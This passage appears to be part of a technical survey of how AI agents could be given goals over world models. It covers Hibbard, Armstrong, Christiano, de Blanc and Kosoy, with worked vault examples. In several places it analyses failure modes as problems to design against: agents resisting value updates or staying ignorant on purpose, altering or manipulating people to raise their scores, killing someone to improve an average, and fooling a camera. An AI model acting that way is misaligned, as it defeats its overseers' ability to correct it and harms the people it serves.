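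This could reverse the goal in his first example. A model that replaces $r$ with a variable that always has the opposite value, and adjusts the other rules to fit, produces exactly the same observations. It needs two extra negations, so the agent rejects it as longer. In a language that happened to give it the shorter code, the agent would adopt it. The specification would then match the reversed variable, and the agent would set $a$ to the opposite of $r$ at every step while calculating that its performance was perfect.

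An agent that uses a mixture stays uncertain about which program is right. Suppose training in the vault has ruled out program B and left A, in which the vault holds a diamond, and A′, in which it holds glass. On the first machine, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A. An agent that averages over both programs gives guarding a utility of 4/5 and would accept an offer worth 0.9 for the vault. Hibbard's agent adopts A, gives guarding a utility of 1 and refuses the offer. On the second machine, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A′. Hibbard's agent adopts A′ and would accept any offer worth more than 0, whereas the averaging agent would accept only offers worth more than 1/5.

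A stochastic program could represent the uncertainty by choosing at random, at the start, whether the stone is diamond or glass. But it would print the same images as A and A′, so the images would not be evidence for it over them, and the random choice normally takes extra bits. The agent will therefore tend to adopt a program in which the stone is definitely one or the other. The exceptions in Hibbard's seven-step cycle, by contrast, show up in the observations, so a program that leaves them out predicts badly and the agent won't adopt it.

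The 2015 book contains a result about programs that settle into a single long-run pattern when the agent acts at random. If such a program keeps a chance of being adopted as the history grows, it must produce every finite sequence of actions and observations as often as the true program does. This is reassuring about the program's predictions, but it places no condition on its internal states.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that his method needs an accurate model, but points out that an inaccurate one causes simpler disasters anyway. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves trying to dry their hair. That person wrongly predicts what will happen when they pull the trigger, so a safe test could expose the mistake beforehand. But an agent that adopts A′ when the stone is a diamond makes no false prediction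 about anything it will ever observe.

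## The view that goals should be read off humans found in the model

Hibbard's specifications have to pick out "John Smith" or "healthy" among the internal states of a program that the agent has not yet written. If the model describes people well enough to converse with them, the designer can instead define utility as those people's judgment of each possible future. Nobody then has to describe a diamond in terms of the model's states, but the agent has to find the diamond's owner in its model and work out what the owner wants.

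Hibbard doubted that people could write down their own values. He cited a survey of psychology by Muehlhauser and Helm that describes experiments where men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes handed a man the photograph he had not chosen, and many of the men readily explained why they had preferred it. Hibbard also pointed out that translation programs that learned from large samples of real language beat those built on linguists' rules. He concluded that an AI should learn human values statistically. But an AI would have to be powerful to learn them accurately, and it wouldn't be safe at that level of power until it had learned them.

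### A first stage that only learns

In 2012, Hibbard split the work between two agents to avoid this circularity. The first agent only searches for the most probable program given its history. It has no planning formula and takes no actions.

Learning an accurate model still requires a history that contains actions. Hibbard has many surrogate agents take these actions, each by talking with one person in natural language and pictures. The surrogates do not communicate with each other, so none can model society as a whole. The first agent watches these conversations and how people interact with each other and with physical objects. It reports its model after a period the designers choose.

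Hibbard proved that this agent reports the model accurately and does nothing else. It ranks programs by a score that depends only on the program and on a history that ends before the agent reports anything, so a false report cannot raise the score. The agent also makes no predictions about how people will use its report.

The proof covers the formula, but a real computer running the search would be part of the physical world and have limited resources. Hibbard addresses these issues only in later designs. He also assumes that the surrogates are safe AI systems of roughly human level, so someone must already have solved a smaller version of the safety problem.

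### Asking the people in the model

The second agent acts in the world, and its utility comes from the people in the model. Its designers give it a list of the people alive when it starts. To find out how much a person values some history, the agent puts the question to the model of that person and receives a number between 0 and 1. The model is stochastic, so the same question can get different answers. If $z$ is the sequence of internal states so far, $z'$ is any continuation in which the person answers within a time limit, and $w(z')$ is the answer, the person's value is

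$$\frac{\sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z)\, w(z')}{\sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z)} .$$

Suppose the modeled owner of the vault answers 0.9 with probability 0.6, answers 0.4 with probability 0.2, and otherwise doesn't answer in time. The value is (0.54 + 0.08)/0.8, or about 0.78. For young children, the agent asks the models of their parents or guardians.

Nobody has to interpret the model's internal states to get this number, because the questions and answers pass through the same interface as the agent's ordinary actions and observations. Hibbard considered this essential, since people don't know how to explain human behaviour by examining such a program.

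In the simplest version of this design, the agent asks people in the future how they like that future. An agent can maximise their answers by changing the people, for instance with brain surgery that makes them content with anything. Hibbard admitted that his 2001 proposal, which rewarded an AI for happy faces and voices, had this flaw. He therefore had present people judge the future. The agent runs two copies of the model, one at the present and one at the end of a possible future. It connects them so that the present person can look around the future world through pictures and sound before scoring it.

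The agent then applies a function $f$, which rises more steeply at the low end, to each score and averages the results. With $f(x) = (3x - x^2)/2$, raising a person's score from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.135 to that person's term, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.065. Hibbard considered maximising the lowest score instead, following the philosopher John Rawls, but then one person whom nothing could satisfy would leave the agent unable to improve its utility.

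The list contains the people alive now, because an agent that could add names would gain by creating people who are easy to please. If the model predicts that a listed person will be dead at the time of judging, that person's score is 0. Suppose that three people would give scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Ignoring $f$, the average is 0.6. If the third person's death removed them from the list, the average would rise to 0.85, and the agent would have a reason to kill them. If they stay on the list with a score of 0, the average falls to about 0.57.

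Hibbard argued that every sane person gives human extinction almost the lowest possible value, so this agent would not cause it. He offered no proof that the agent avoids all unintended behaviour, and noted that the modeled people look at the future instead of living in it.

Another weakness is that the modeled owner judges by pictures the agent draws from the model's observations. Programs A and A′ give the same observations whether the stone in the vault is diamond or glass, so the owner will score both alike. If the agent has taped a photograph over the lens in some future, the owner may see the photograph too. Asking people removes the need to find "diamond" in the model's states, but the judges can't see those states unless someone builds a way to show them.

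### Values that change while the agent acts

People's values change, and Hibbard thought it would be a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world by our old values, just as we wouldn't want to live under the prejudices of past centuries. The second agent should therefore update its model and its utility function periodically, but like his earlier agent, it may have a motive to prevent the updates.

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when an agent has such a motive. In his example, an agent gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can first ask which goal is right. If it asks, it will believe the answer.

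Suppose the agent judges every outcome by its present, mixed values. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake a cake, worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, or kill three people, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it kills three people and gets 1.5, so it doesn't ask. This mistake is easy to fix by having the agent judge each outcome by the values it will have been taught in that outcome, which makes asking worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

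A second version survives the repair. Suppose that the agent already knows the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth 1. Not asking leaves its values evenly split and is worth 1.5, so the agent stays ignorant on purpose. Armstrong's remedy is to require that no action can change the expected probability that a utility function $u$ is the correct one, whatever other fact $h$ the agent might learn:

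$$E\big[P(u \text{ correct} \mid h, a)\big] = P(u \text{ correct} \mid h) .$$

The condition has to mention $h$ because of a third version, in which the agent knows it can produce three of one thing and one of the other, but doesn't know which is which. It expects to hear that "the moral option is the hard one". Hearing this would leave cake and death equally probable overall but cut the agent's expected utility from 1.5 to 1, so the agent would avoid hearing it.

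The condition treats the right values as a fixed fact that the agent is learning about, but Hibbard's agent follows people whose values change, partly because of its own actions. Armstrong's other solution, an "indifferent" agent, fits that case better. This agent maximises one utility function before a change and another after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

### Agents that model their own values

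Hibbard's last design begins with a different difficulty. An agent that plans by looking ahead cannot work out what it would do with a faster computer, because that calculation would need the faster computer. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, replaces looking ahead with learning from the past:

1. For each earlier action, the agent adds up the utility obtained since then, giving later steps less weight.
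2. It inserts these totals into its history as if they were observations.
3. It searches for the most probable program that produces the extended history, including the totals.
4. It uses that program to predict the total for each possible next action and takes the action with the highest one.

If the totals rose each time someone added hardware, the agent can learn that more hardware is valuable without simulating its improved self. Hibbard compares this to research on predicting a chess program's playing strength from how many moves ahead it searches.

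The agent learns the whole procedure that produces its values, including how they are updated, so no separate rule has to overwrite its goals. In an email to the researcher Benja Fallenstein, Hibbard (2015) called Armstrong's problem one case of a conflict between an agent's utility function and its definition, a conflict this framework can avoid.

The totals still depend on whose values count. If the agent scores each action by the values people held just before it, the totals reflect changes in human values, but the agent can learn that altering people raises the totals. If it scores all actions by the values people hold at one moment, it gains nothing by altering people. But the design also moves that moment forward as time passes, and the agent may act to remove the part of its definition that does this.

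Hibbard chose the first option and added a test. Let $V_n$ be the value that people at step $n$ give to everything that happened after the action at step $i$, and define

$$\delta(n) = V_n - V_{i-1} .$$

Both terms concern the same events, so a positive $\delta(n)$ means that people have become easier to please since the action. If an action fails the test, its total becomes 0. Hibbard offers three versions of the test:

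- $\delta(n)$ is never positive.
- The sum of all $\delta(n)$ is not positive.
- The sum is not positive when later steps count more, the first step once, the second twice and so on.

Suppose a propaganda campaign annoys people at first and wins them over later, with differences of −0.3, 0 and +0.2. The plain sum is −0.1, so the campaign passes the second test. The weighted sum is −0.3 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.3, so it fails the third. It also fails the first.

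All three tests treat manipulation and education alike. A music teacher who helps people enjoy the concerts they already attend would fail them, while an action that makes people harder to please would pass. The tests also judge only past actions, so the agent must generalise correctly to new ones. Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that it would do so, and suggested estimating the probability instead.

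### A person specified by data

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a goal that doesn't require the agent to locate anyone in its world model. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way to find the right goal instead of specifying the goal itself. Christiano did not consider his version an adequate solution, but he presented it as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

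The definition first conditions a universal prior on recorded data about one person, such as brain scans, which yields a mathematical model of the person. It then places the model in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power and as much time as the person needs to think. At the end, the process outputs a number, $U$, which the AI acts to maximize.

The AI doesn't have to run this process. In the LessWrong discussion *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, Christiano explains that people can already reason about what the process would output, so an AI as capable as people could too. For example, it could infer that the hypothetical person would disapprove of torture. That person could also steer the AI in detail by making the number depend on the AI's behavior.

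One commenter tested this claim by replacing the brain scans in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which no practical computer could recover the data. The definition would say to search all possible data until something matched the code. Mathematically, this specifies the same person, and torturing people is probably still bad according to $U$. But an AI that couldn't break the code couldn't learn this from the definition alone. It would have to realise that the definition refers to someone in its own world. Christiano hoped that the AI would see that it could watch people or ask them.

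Commenters also worried about the process itself:

- The AI might use up the universe's resources to calculate $U$, or do great damage before it understood what $U$ rewarded.
- The person might become resentful or mentally ill, might procrastinate forever, or might come to have different values.
- The AI might influence the hypothetical person's decision, since that person would be thinking about how the AI will act.

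Christiano replied to the second worry that the person could use the computers to create pleasant surroundings and company. But he conceded that people who discover they are in a hypothetical situation might change their minds about how much hypothetical people matter. One answer to the third worry was that the process should receive no input from the AI, although another commenter thought the simulated researchers might later choose to simulate the AI anyway.

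This design replaces Hibbard's list with a single person and his quick score with long reflection. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues for the second change on the grounds that we want an AI's beliefs to remain open to new evidence and ideas, as human values have been, and don't want it to learn static human values.

### Preferences of physical structures

Both designs begin with a person someone has chosen. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) instead starts from a world that contains only physics. Preference utilitarianism is the ethical theory that we should satisfy the preferences of all beings that have them. Earlier formalizations assumed agents as basic parts of the world. The pseudonymous blogger niplav (2023) asks where in the world preferences are located and which physical structures have them.

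Oesterheld's world models are cellular automata, the family of cell grids to which the Game of Life belongs. An agent in such a world is a pattern of cells. For a pattern $s$ and a possible utility function $u$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(u \mid s) \propto P(s \mid u)\, P(u) .$$

The factor $P(s \mid u)$ is high if something that pursued $u$ would probably look like $s$. Averaging the utility functions with weights $P(u \mid s)$ gives the pattern's expected satisfaction with a history of the grid, which the ethical theory then sums over patterns. This requires no list of people, but someone has to choose both probabilities, and $P(s \mid u)$ amounts to a theory of how agents pursue goals. Oesterheld calls the result a first step that is not immediately applicable.

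Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (2022), short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", applies a similar idea to an acting AI. It relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, her theory of which computations a physical world runs. A precursor is an agent, such as one of the AI's programmers, who could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. The AI looks for precursors in its hypotheses, selects its intended users from among them, infers their utility functions and acts to satisfy them. It can't gain a precursor by creating a contented person later, since that person had no influence on whether the AI came to exist.

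Kosoy extracts a utility function by asking how hard the agent's results would be to match by chance. If $K(u)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $u$, the score of $u$ for an agent is

$$\frac{2^{-K(u)}}{\Pr[\text{a random policy does at least as well by } u]} .$$

A goal scores highly if it is simple to state and few random policies would achieve it as well as the agent does.

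### The same behaviour under opposite goals

Kosoy's score responds to a general problem with inferring goals from behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's 2018 paper *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* describes a person as a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Observers see only the actions. The paper proves that any reward function fits any behaviour given a suitable planner, and that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

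Suppose that a guard locks the vault every night. At least four pairs fit:

| What the guard wants | How the guard plans | What an AI would do for the guard |
|---|---|---|
| the diamond kept safe | chooses the best action | move the diamond to a stronger vault |
| the diamond stolen | always chooses the worst action | let the thieves in |
| nothing | locks the vault out of habit | anything |
| to perform exactly these actions | chooses the best action | make sure the guard can go on turning the key |

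Watching the guard for longer doesn't help, because all four pairs predict the same actions. Program length doesn't favour the first pair either. The second pair adds two minus signs to it, one for the reward and one for the planner, so it is longer by a small constant. For the third and fourth, let $\pi$ be the guard's behaviour. The true planner $p$ and reward $R$ together produce $\pi$, which gives

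$$K(\pi) \le K(p) + K(R) + c$$

for some constant $c$. The third pair consists of a program for $\pi$ and an empty reward, so its length is about $K(\pi)$. It is therefore never much longer than the true pair and may be shorter. The fourth pair needs a program for $\pi$ and an instruction to reward following it, which gives the same result.

The ambiguity resembles the one between program A, with its diamond, and A′, with its glass, where two worlds matched every percept. But the guard's goal is ambiguous even in a single world in which every atom is known, so better world models can't remove the ambiguity.

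One reply is to add an assumption about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that such assumptions are necessary, and that they amount to value judgments because no observation could supply them. Kosoy's score includes an assumption of this kind. Suppose the first goal takes 20 bits to describe, the second 21, the third 1 and the fourth 60, and that the prior over random policies favours simple ones.

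| Goal | Chance that a random policy does at least as well | Score |
|---|---|---|
| diamond safe | $2^{-50}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| diamond stolen | about 1 | about $2^{-21}$ |
| nothing | 1 | $2^{-1}$ |
| exactly these actions | about $2^{-60}$ | about 1 |

The first goal wins by a factor of about a billion because the score assumes that the guard is good at getting what they want, which rules out a planner that always chooses the worst action. The same assumption could give the wrong answer for a person who regularly acts against their own interests.

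Hibbard and Christiano avoid the theorem differently, by not splitting behaviour into goals and planning. Hibbard takes the modeled person's score as the value, and Christiano takes whatever number the reflection produces. This also assumes that people's answers under the chosen conditions express what they value, and the men who defended a photograph they hadn't chosen are a reason to doubt that.

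### When the model of people is wrong

In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans examined what happens when a designer's assumption about planning is slightly false. They warned that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, can infer the wrong preferences if its model misrepresents what people know, which actions are open to them or how far ahead they plan.

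For example, suppose the vault has a back door that the guard doesn't know about. The guard locks the front door every night and never touches the back one. A model that assumes the guard knows the building implies that the guard doesn't mind theft through the back, and a thousand more nights of the same behaviour strengthen that conclusion. The model predicts the guard's usual behaviour perfectly, so checking its predictions doesn't reveal the mistake. The mistake does harm when an AI acts on it, for instance by leaving the back door open to save money on locks.

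A designer can let the model include ignorance, so that the guard's behaviour might come from not knowing about the door. But each allowance for error adds planners that fit the data, which restores some of the ambiguity that the assumption removed.

All of these methods also need a person in the model, and a model that predicts well may not contain one. Hibbard's agent takes as its model the most probable program given its whole history. That program might describe people only as crowd averages, or share one set of variables among thousands of conversations. He still expected the agent to learn to predict individuals, as old friends can finish each other's sentences. His design needs only a model that answers as each person would.

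But the surrogates' conversations test those answers only on the questions asked in them. Nothing in the training history resembles asking someone who is walking through a simulated future, "How much do you value this world?" Two programs may fit every recorded conversation and still answer that question differently. Designers could compare some answers with those of the real people, but Hibbard notes that there are far too many possible futures for real people to judge each one.

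Christiano's definition has the opposite problem. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, points out that if the universe follows short laws, the simplest program that reproduces a person's behaviour may describe the whole universe. Such a program predicts the person correctly, but nothing in it marks where the person ends, so a definition that places "the person" in a room with an unlimited computer has no separate person to move. The simplest program might even describe a more powerful agent who is simulating the person and can change what the person sees. The number that the AI maximises would then depend on that agent's choices.

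## The view that hypotheses must map into a fixed ontology

Hibbard and Christiano describe something, such as a person, and leave the agent to find it or build it from data. A designer can instead write a small model of the world, define utility on its states, and require every other model to come with a translation into it. Anything that translates to the state called "diamond" then counts as a diamond.

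De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposed a way to construct such a translation. An agent has an ontological crisis when it adopts a new model of the world in which its old goal has no clear meaning. One of his examples is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designer defined by the motion of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer evaluate its goal.

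De Blanc imagined that the programmer would write a utility function for one ontology and a fixed procedure would translate it to all the others before anyone turned the agent on. Every hypothesis would then have a utility, as Mennen's formula requires, without anyone having to examine each one. De Blanc's paper works out the translation for a single old model and a single new one.

### Translating one finite model into another

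De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a percept with probabilities that depend only on the new state. The table $T^x$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under action $x$, and the table $A$ holds the probabilities of percepts. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

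The translation $\phi$ assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state $s$ is the average over the old states $t$ it might correspond to:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U_0(t) .$$

De Blanc wanted $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states. If the two models were nearly identical except for the names, $\phi$ should come close to renaming the states. To measure this, he added a second map $\psi$ from old states to new ones (he writes it $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be an exact inverse). Together, the maps should let each model simulate the other. For example, to predict an action's effect in the new model, we translate the current state with $\phi$, apply the old model's table, and translate the result back with $\psi$.

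The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far such a prediction is from the truth. For a true distribution $P$ and an approximation $Q$, it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log_2 \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)} .$$

It is 0 when the two agree, and it is infinite if $Q$ gives probability 0 to something that can happen. For tables, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The best maps are those that minimise

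$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi) .$$

The paper's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two percept terms, which makes the table sizes incompatible. The version here follows de Blanc's prose explanation.

### A corridor with one more place than expected

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. The agent then learns the corridor has five places.

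De Blanc's program started with random maps and improved them by small changes until no small change helped. Different starting points led to different results. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

| Place in the new model | Corresponding place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 1/2 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The new right end therefore has a utility of 1 and the other four places have a utility of 0, as most people would expect.

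To see how the criterion scores these maps, suppose the agent moves right from new place 3 to new place 4. The map $\phi$ translates new place 3 to old place 2 with probability 0.503 and to old place 3 with probability 0.496. In the old model, moving right from these places leads to places 3 and 4, respectively. The map $\psi$ then sends old place 3 to new place 4 with probability 0.715, and always sends old place 4 to new place 5. The true result gets a probability of 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36, which adds $\log_2(1/0.36)$, or about 1.5 bits, to the total. No map can reduce every term to zero, because the new model has five places and the old one has only four.

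De Blanc considered it barely plausible that the agent should stand one step short of the right end, because the corridor is longer than expected. The percept terms rule this out. If place 4 in the new model corresponded to the right end in the old one, the old model would predict that the agent sees the right end there. The agent sees neither end at place 4, so the divergence would be infinite.

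He also observed that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. The old states do return to themselves with probability at least 0.85, but the new place 3 does so with probability only 0.28, so the old model can't represent a goal of standing exactly there.

### The staircase objection

In the LessWrong discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought that choosing and upgrading ontologies involved so many hard philosophical problems that looking for a specific algorithm was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which changes when the two distributions are swapped. De Blanc always treats a model's own table as the true distribution, which fixes the order but doesn't explain why this measure is better than others. He called the method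 ad hoc and noted that nobody could compute it for large ontologies. He also left open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different sizes and agents whose sensors change.

Thomas Colthurst objected to the averaged utility itself in *Thoughts on "Ontological Crises"*. Suppose an agent believes it is on a line with positions 0 to 9, and its utility is its position. It then learns that the line has 100 positions, 0 to 99, and that each old position covers ten new ones. If $\phi$ rounds down, so that positions 80 to 89 all correspond to 8, the agent gains nothing by moving from 80 to 89 and then gains a whole unit by moving to 90. Colthurst thought the agent's utility should instead rise smoothly, for example as one tenth of the new position.

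A commenter replied that $\phi$ can be stochastic, so its probabilities can shift gradually from one old position to the next. In the corridor, for example, if the four old places have utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the five new ones have utilities of 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4. This shows that a smooth translation is possible, but not that de Blanc's criterion would choose one for the line of 100 positions.

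Colthurst's own solution begins with a prior over utility functions. The agent takes the most probable function whose average over each group of new states equals the utility of the corresponding old state. On the line, the linear function that satisfies this condition is $(x - 4.5)/10$. The designer has to choose the prior, which could favour smooth, symmetrical or simple functions, and Colthurst argued that such choices are unavoidable. For example, if a robot avoids risks with one resource and later discovers another, its original goal doesn't determine how cautious to be with the new one. He would also take the translation between the old and new theories as given instead of searching for it, because the evidence for a new theory usually shows how that theory relates to the old one.

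The rule that names don't matter is a bigger problem for the vault, because it can leave the utility of A's stone undetermined. Suppose the old ontology has one state for a diamond and another for a piece of glass that looks and behaves the same. Swapping the two states leaves every term of the criterion unchanged, so a translation that gives A's stone a utility of 1 has exactly the same score as one that gives it 0. De Blanc's search would return one or the other depending on its random starting point.

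### States defined by what experiments would show

Kosoy's essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* avoids the translation by defining rewards on instrumental states, which have the same meaning in every model. An instrumental state specifies how probable each sequence of observations is for every way the agent might act from now on. Two states that give the same probabilities under every policy are the same instrumental state, even if they come from different models.

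Suppose the agent has one step left and can check either whether the object in the vault sparkles or whether it gives off carbon dioxide in a flame. Each check returns yes or no, so an instrumental state is a pair of numbers, the probabilities of "yes" on the two checks. A diamond is (1, 1), glass is (1, 0), a lump of coal is (0, 1) and an empty vault is (0, 0). The possible states fill the square with these corners.

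Kosoy requires a reward function on instrumental states to be continuous, in much the same sense as Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions, and affine, which means that the reward of a mixture of states is the average of their rewards, weighted as in the mixture. No experiment could distinguish a mixed state from a lottery between its components, so the two must have the same value.

This requirement excludes some natural goals when the experiments are too short. A fair lottery between a diamond and an empty vault and a fair lottery between glass and coal are both the point (0.5, 0.5), so they must have the same reward. But if a diamond is worth 1 and the other three are worth 0, the first lottery should be worth 0.5 and the second 0. With two steps left, the agent could check for sparkle and then use the flame. The two answers would match in the first lottery and differ in the second, so the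 designer can define the reward as the probability of getting "yes" twice.

That definition describes an experiment, and Kosoy shows that every instrumental reward has this form. Her second definition consists of a policy $\pi$ that is certain to stop eventually in every environment, and a bounded payoff $r(h)$ for the history $h$ that it produces. The reward of the state $\mu$ is the expected payoff:

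$$R(\mu) = E_{h \sim \mu^\pi}\big[r(h)\big] .$$

Her first theorem states that the two definitions are equivalent. Every such experiment defines a continuous affine reward, and every continuous affine reward between 0 and 1 is the average result of some experiment with payoffs between −2 and 2.

The result concerns the state at the start of the experiment, so the agent doesn't have to run the experiment to receive the reward. Kosoy's example is Clippy, a hypothetical agent that wants paperclips and can shape scrap metal in a closed box by pulling levers. Opening a shutter lets Clippy see the metal but makes the machinery ruin whatever is inside. Clippy can use the shutter to learn which levers make paperclips, but it must keep the shutter closed most of the time to have paperclips.

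Once the designer has chosen an experiment, every hypothesis automatically gets a utility function, calculated from what the experiment would show in each of its hidden states. A diamond made of classical atoms and a diamond made of nuclei and electrons have the same reward if they would behave alike in the test, so the goal remains defined when the agent's theory of physics changes. However, the designer has to express the goal as an experiment, and anything that would behave like a diamond in every possible test counts as one.

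A designer may find it easier to define utility over one familiar ontology and then extend it to all instrumental states. Kosoy suggests choosing the extension with the shortest description, but leaves this for future research. She doubts that de Blanc's translation would produce an instrumental reward. If the predictions of four states are related like those of the diamond, the glass, the coal and the empty vault, their rewards must be related in the same way, but de Blanc's criterion doesn't enforce this.

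### What the regret bound promises

Instrumental rewards let the agent learn about its goal by experiment, and Kosoy proves a bound on how much it loses while learning. In her setting, the agent sees the complete state of its environment but doesn't know what its actions will do. In her example, a robot sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which metal each ball is made of but must find out which metal is heavier.

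The proof uses an agent that draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Between these episodes, it runs the reward experiment. Let $H$ be roughly the number of steps the agent plans for. As $H$ grows, the average regret per step is at most about

$$C \sqrt[3]{(\tau + t)(D_1 + 1)(D_2 + 1)\,\frac{\ln H}{H}} .$$

Here $C$ is a fixed constant, and $\tau$ limits how much the agent can lose by starting from a bad state instead of a good one. $t$ is the longest expected duration of the experiment, while $D_1$ and $D_2$ measure how complicated the set of possible reward functions is. The bound approaches 0 slowly. Raising $H$ from a thousand to a million steps lowers it by a factor of about eight. When the agent sees its rewards directly, a square root replaces the cube root and the bound falls faster.

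The theorem covers only a finite set of fully visible states and an average over worlds drawn from the agent's own prior. Kosoy left hidden states, like the ones in the vault, for a later essay. The formula also describes only the long run, and she notes that terms it leaves out may matter in practice.

It also assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. If burning the only stone in the vault destroys it for good, $\tau$ is infinite and the bound is vacuous. Kosoy suggests adding an advisor who knows which actions to avoid. She expects a similar bound to hold in that case but does not prove it.

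Some goals depend on the past as well as the present state, such as keeping the same diamond that was in the vault yesterday. Kosoy calls rewards for such goals semi-instrumental because an agent that forgets its history may lose the ability to measure them. To describe goal-directed behaviour, she prefers rewards that depend only on the present state, because for any policy, however unintelligent, one can construct a semi-instrumental reward that makes it the best policy.

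### A fixed ontology with open rules

A designer who wants to value things that no experiment reveals needs a different design. Kosoy has also proposed defining the reward on a fixed model, where every hypothesis includes a map into that model. She builds this on the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has sets of states, actions and observations, a starting state, and a reward for each state. For each state and action, it gives a probability distribution over the next state and observation. The agent sees the observations but not the states.

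If a fixed ontology gave each pair of state and action a single distribution, the designer would have to know the laws of the world in advance. Kosoy gives each pair a set of distributions instead. For example, the set for guarding might contain every distribution in which the diamond stays in the vault with a probability between 0.9 and 1. The set must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two distributions in it is also in it. It must also be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, here the probabilities 0.9 and 1. The agent plans for the worst distribution in the set, much as Wyeth and Hutter's agent does with its credal set.

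A hypothesis is then a more detailed model together with an interpretation map $\iota$, which assigns a state of the ontology to each state of the model. The map must send the model's starting state to the ontology's starting state. For any state $s$ and action $a$ of the model, applying $\iota$ to each possible next state must give a distribution in the set that the ontology allows for $\iota(s)$ and $a$. The utility of $s$ is the reward of $\iota(s)$.

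AIXI-atomic shows why the rules need to be open. Suppose its ontology requires carbon atoms to remain carbon atoms. A nuclear hypothesis can map each nucleus with six protons to a carbon atom, but the map breaks the rule when a nuclear reaction changes the number of protons. If the ontology instead allows atoms to change type with any probability, the nuclear hypothesis fits, and the agent keeps counting diamonds.

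### Maps and experiments in the vault

A small ontology for the vault might have a starting state and three others: "diamond", "glass" and "empty". It allows the following results, with any probabilities.

| Action | State afterwards | Camera image |
|---|---|---|
| guard | diamond or glass | diamond |
| guard | empty | empty vault |
| tape | empty | diamond |

Suppose the state "diamond" has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0. After guarding, program A, in which the stone is a diamond, maps to "diamond", and program A′, in which it is glass, maps to "glass". The two programs print the same images but have different utilities, which is impossible with an instrumental reward.

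But the rules also permit the opposite maps. In this ontology, diamond and glass obey the same rules and produce the same images, so the designer's prior can include A with a map that sends its stone to "glass". Each hypothesis must therefore pair a program with a map, and the prior must assign a weight to each pair. Observations never change the relative probability of two hypotheses that pair the same program with different maps.

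The rules do exclude some programs, such as one that contains only a rule for drawing a diamond image and ends up in the same state whether the agent guards or tapes. The ontology requires that state to be "diamond" or "glass" after guarding and "empty" after taping, so the program has no valid map. Adding one bit that records the agent's action gives it a valid map. The program can then count as containing a diamond, even though that bit is all it stores about the vault.

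Suppose the agent can touch the stone with a heat probe, which distinguishes diamond from glass without damaging either. The designer adds the probe's results to the ontology, and A and A′ now predict different readings. Only one map for each program obeys the rules, and an instrumental reward based on the probe gives the same utilities.

Suppose the agent has guarded once and seen a diamond image, which rules out program B. The odds of A against A′ are 4 to 1 on the first universal machine from the earlier calculation and 1 to 4 on the second. Selling the vault is still worth 0.4, and we ignore any utility lost to the test.

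| Plan | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| keep the stone without testing it | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| sell it without testing it | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| test it, keep a diamond and sell glass | 0.88 | 0.52 |

With either machine, the agent tests the stone and then does the same thing with the same stone. Without the test, an agent with interpretation maps would again make a choice that depends on the machine. Kosoy leaves open what guarantees an agent could have when its hypotheses differ only in ways it can't observe.

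### Utility over the computations a world runs

Before Kosoy proposed this design, she and Alex Appel had objected that such maps make hypotheses longer and so distort the prior. Once a hypothesis contains a map that identifies paperclips, it takes few extra bits to add a law such as "when all paperclips are red, a constant of physics doubles". Without the map, that law would be extremely long. A powerful agent in another possible universe could also simulate a world whose details make the map very short, and so make the simulation more probable than the real world.

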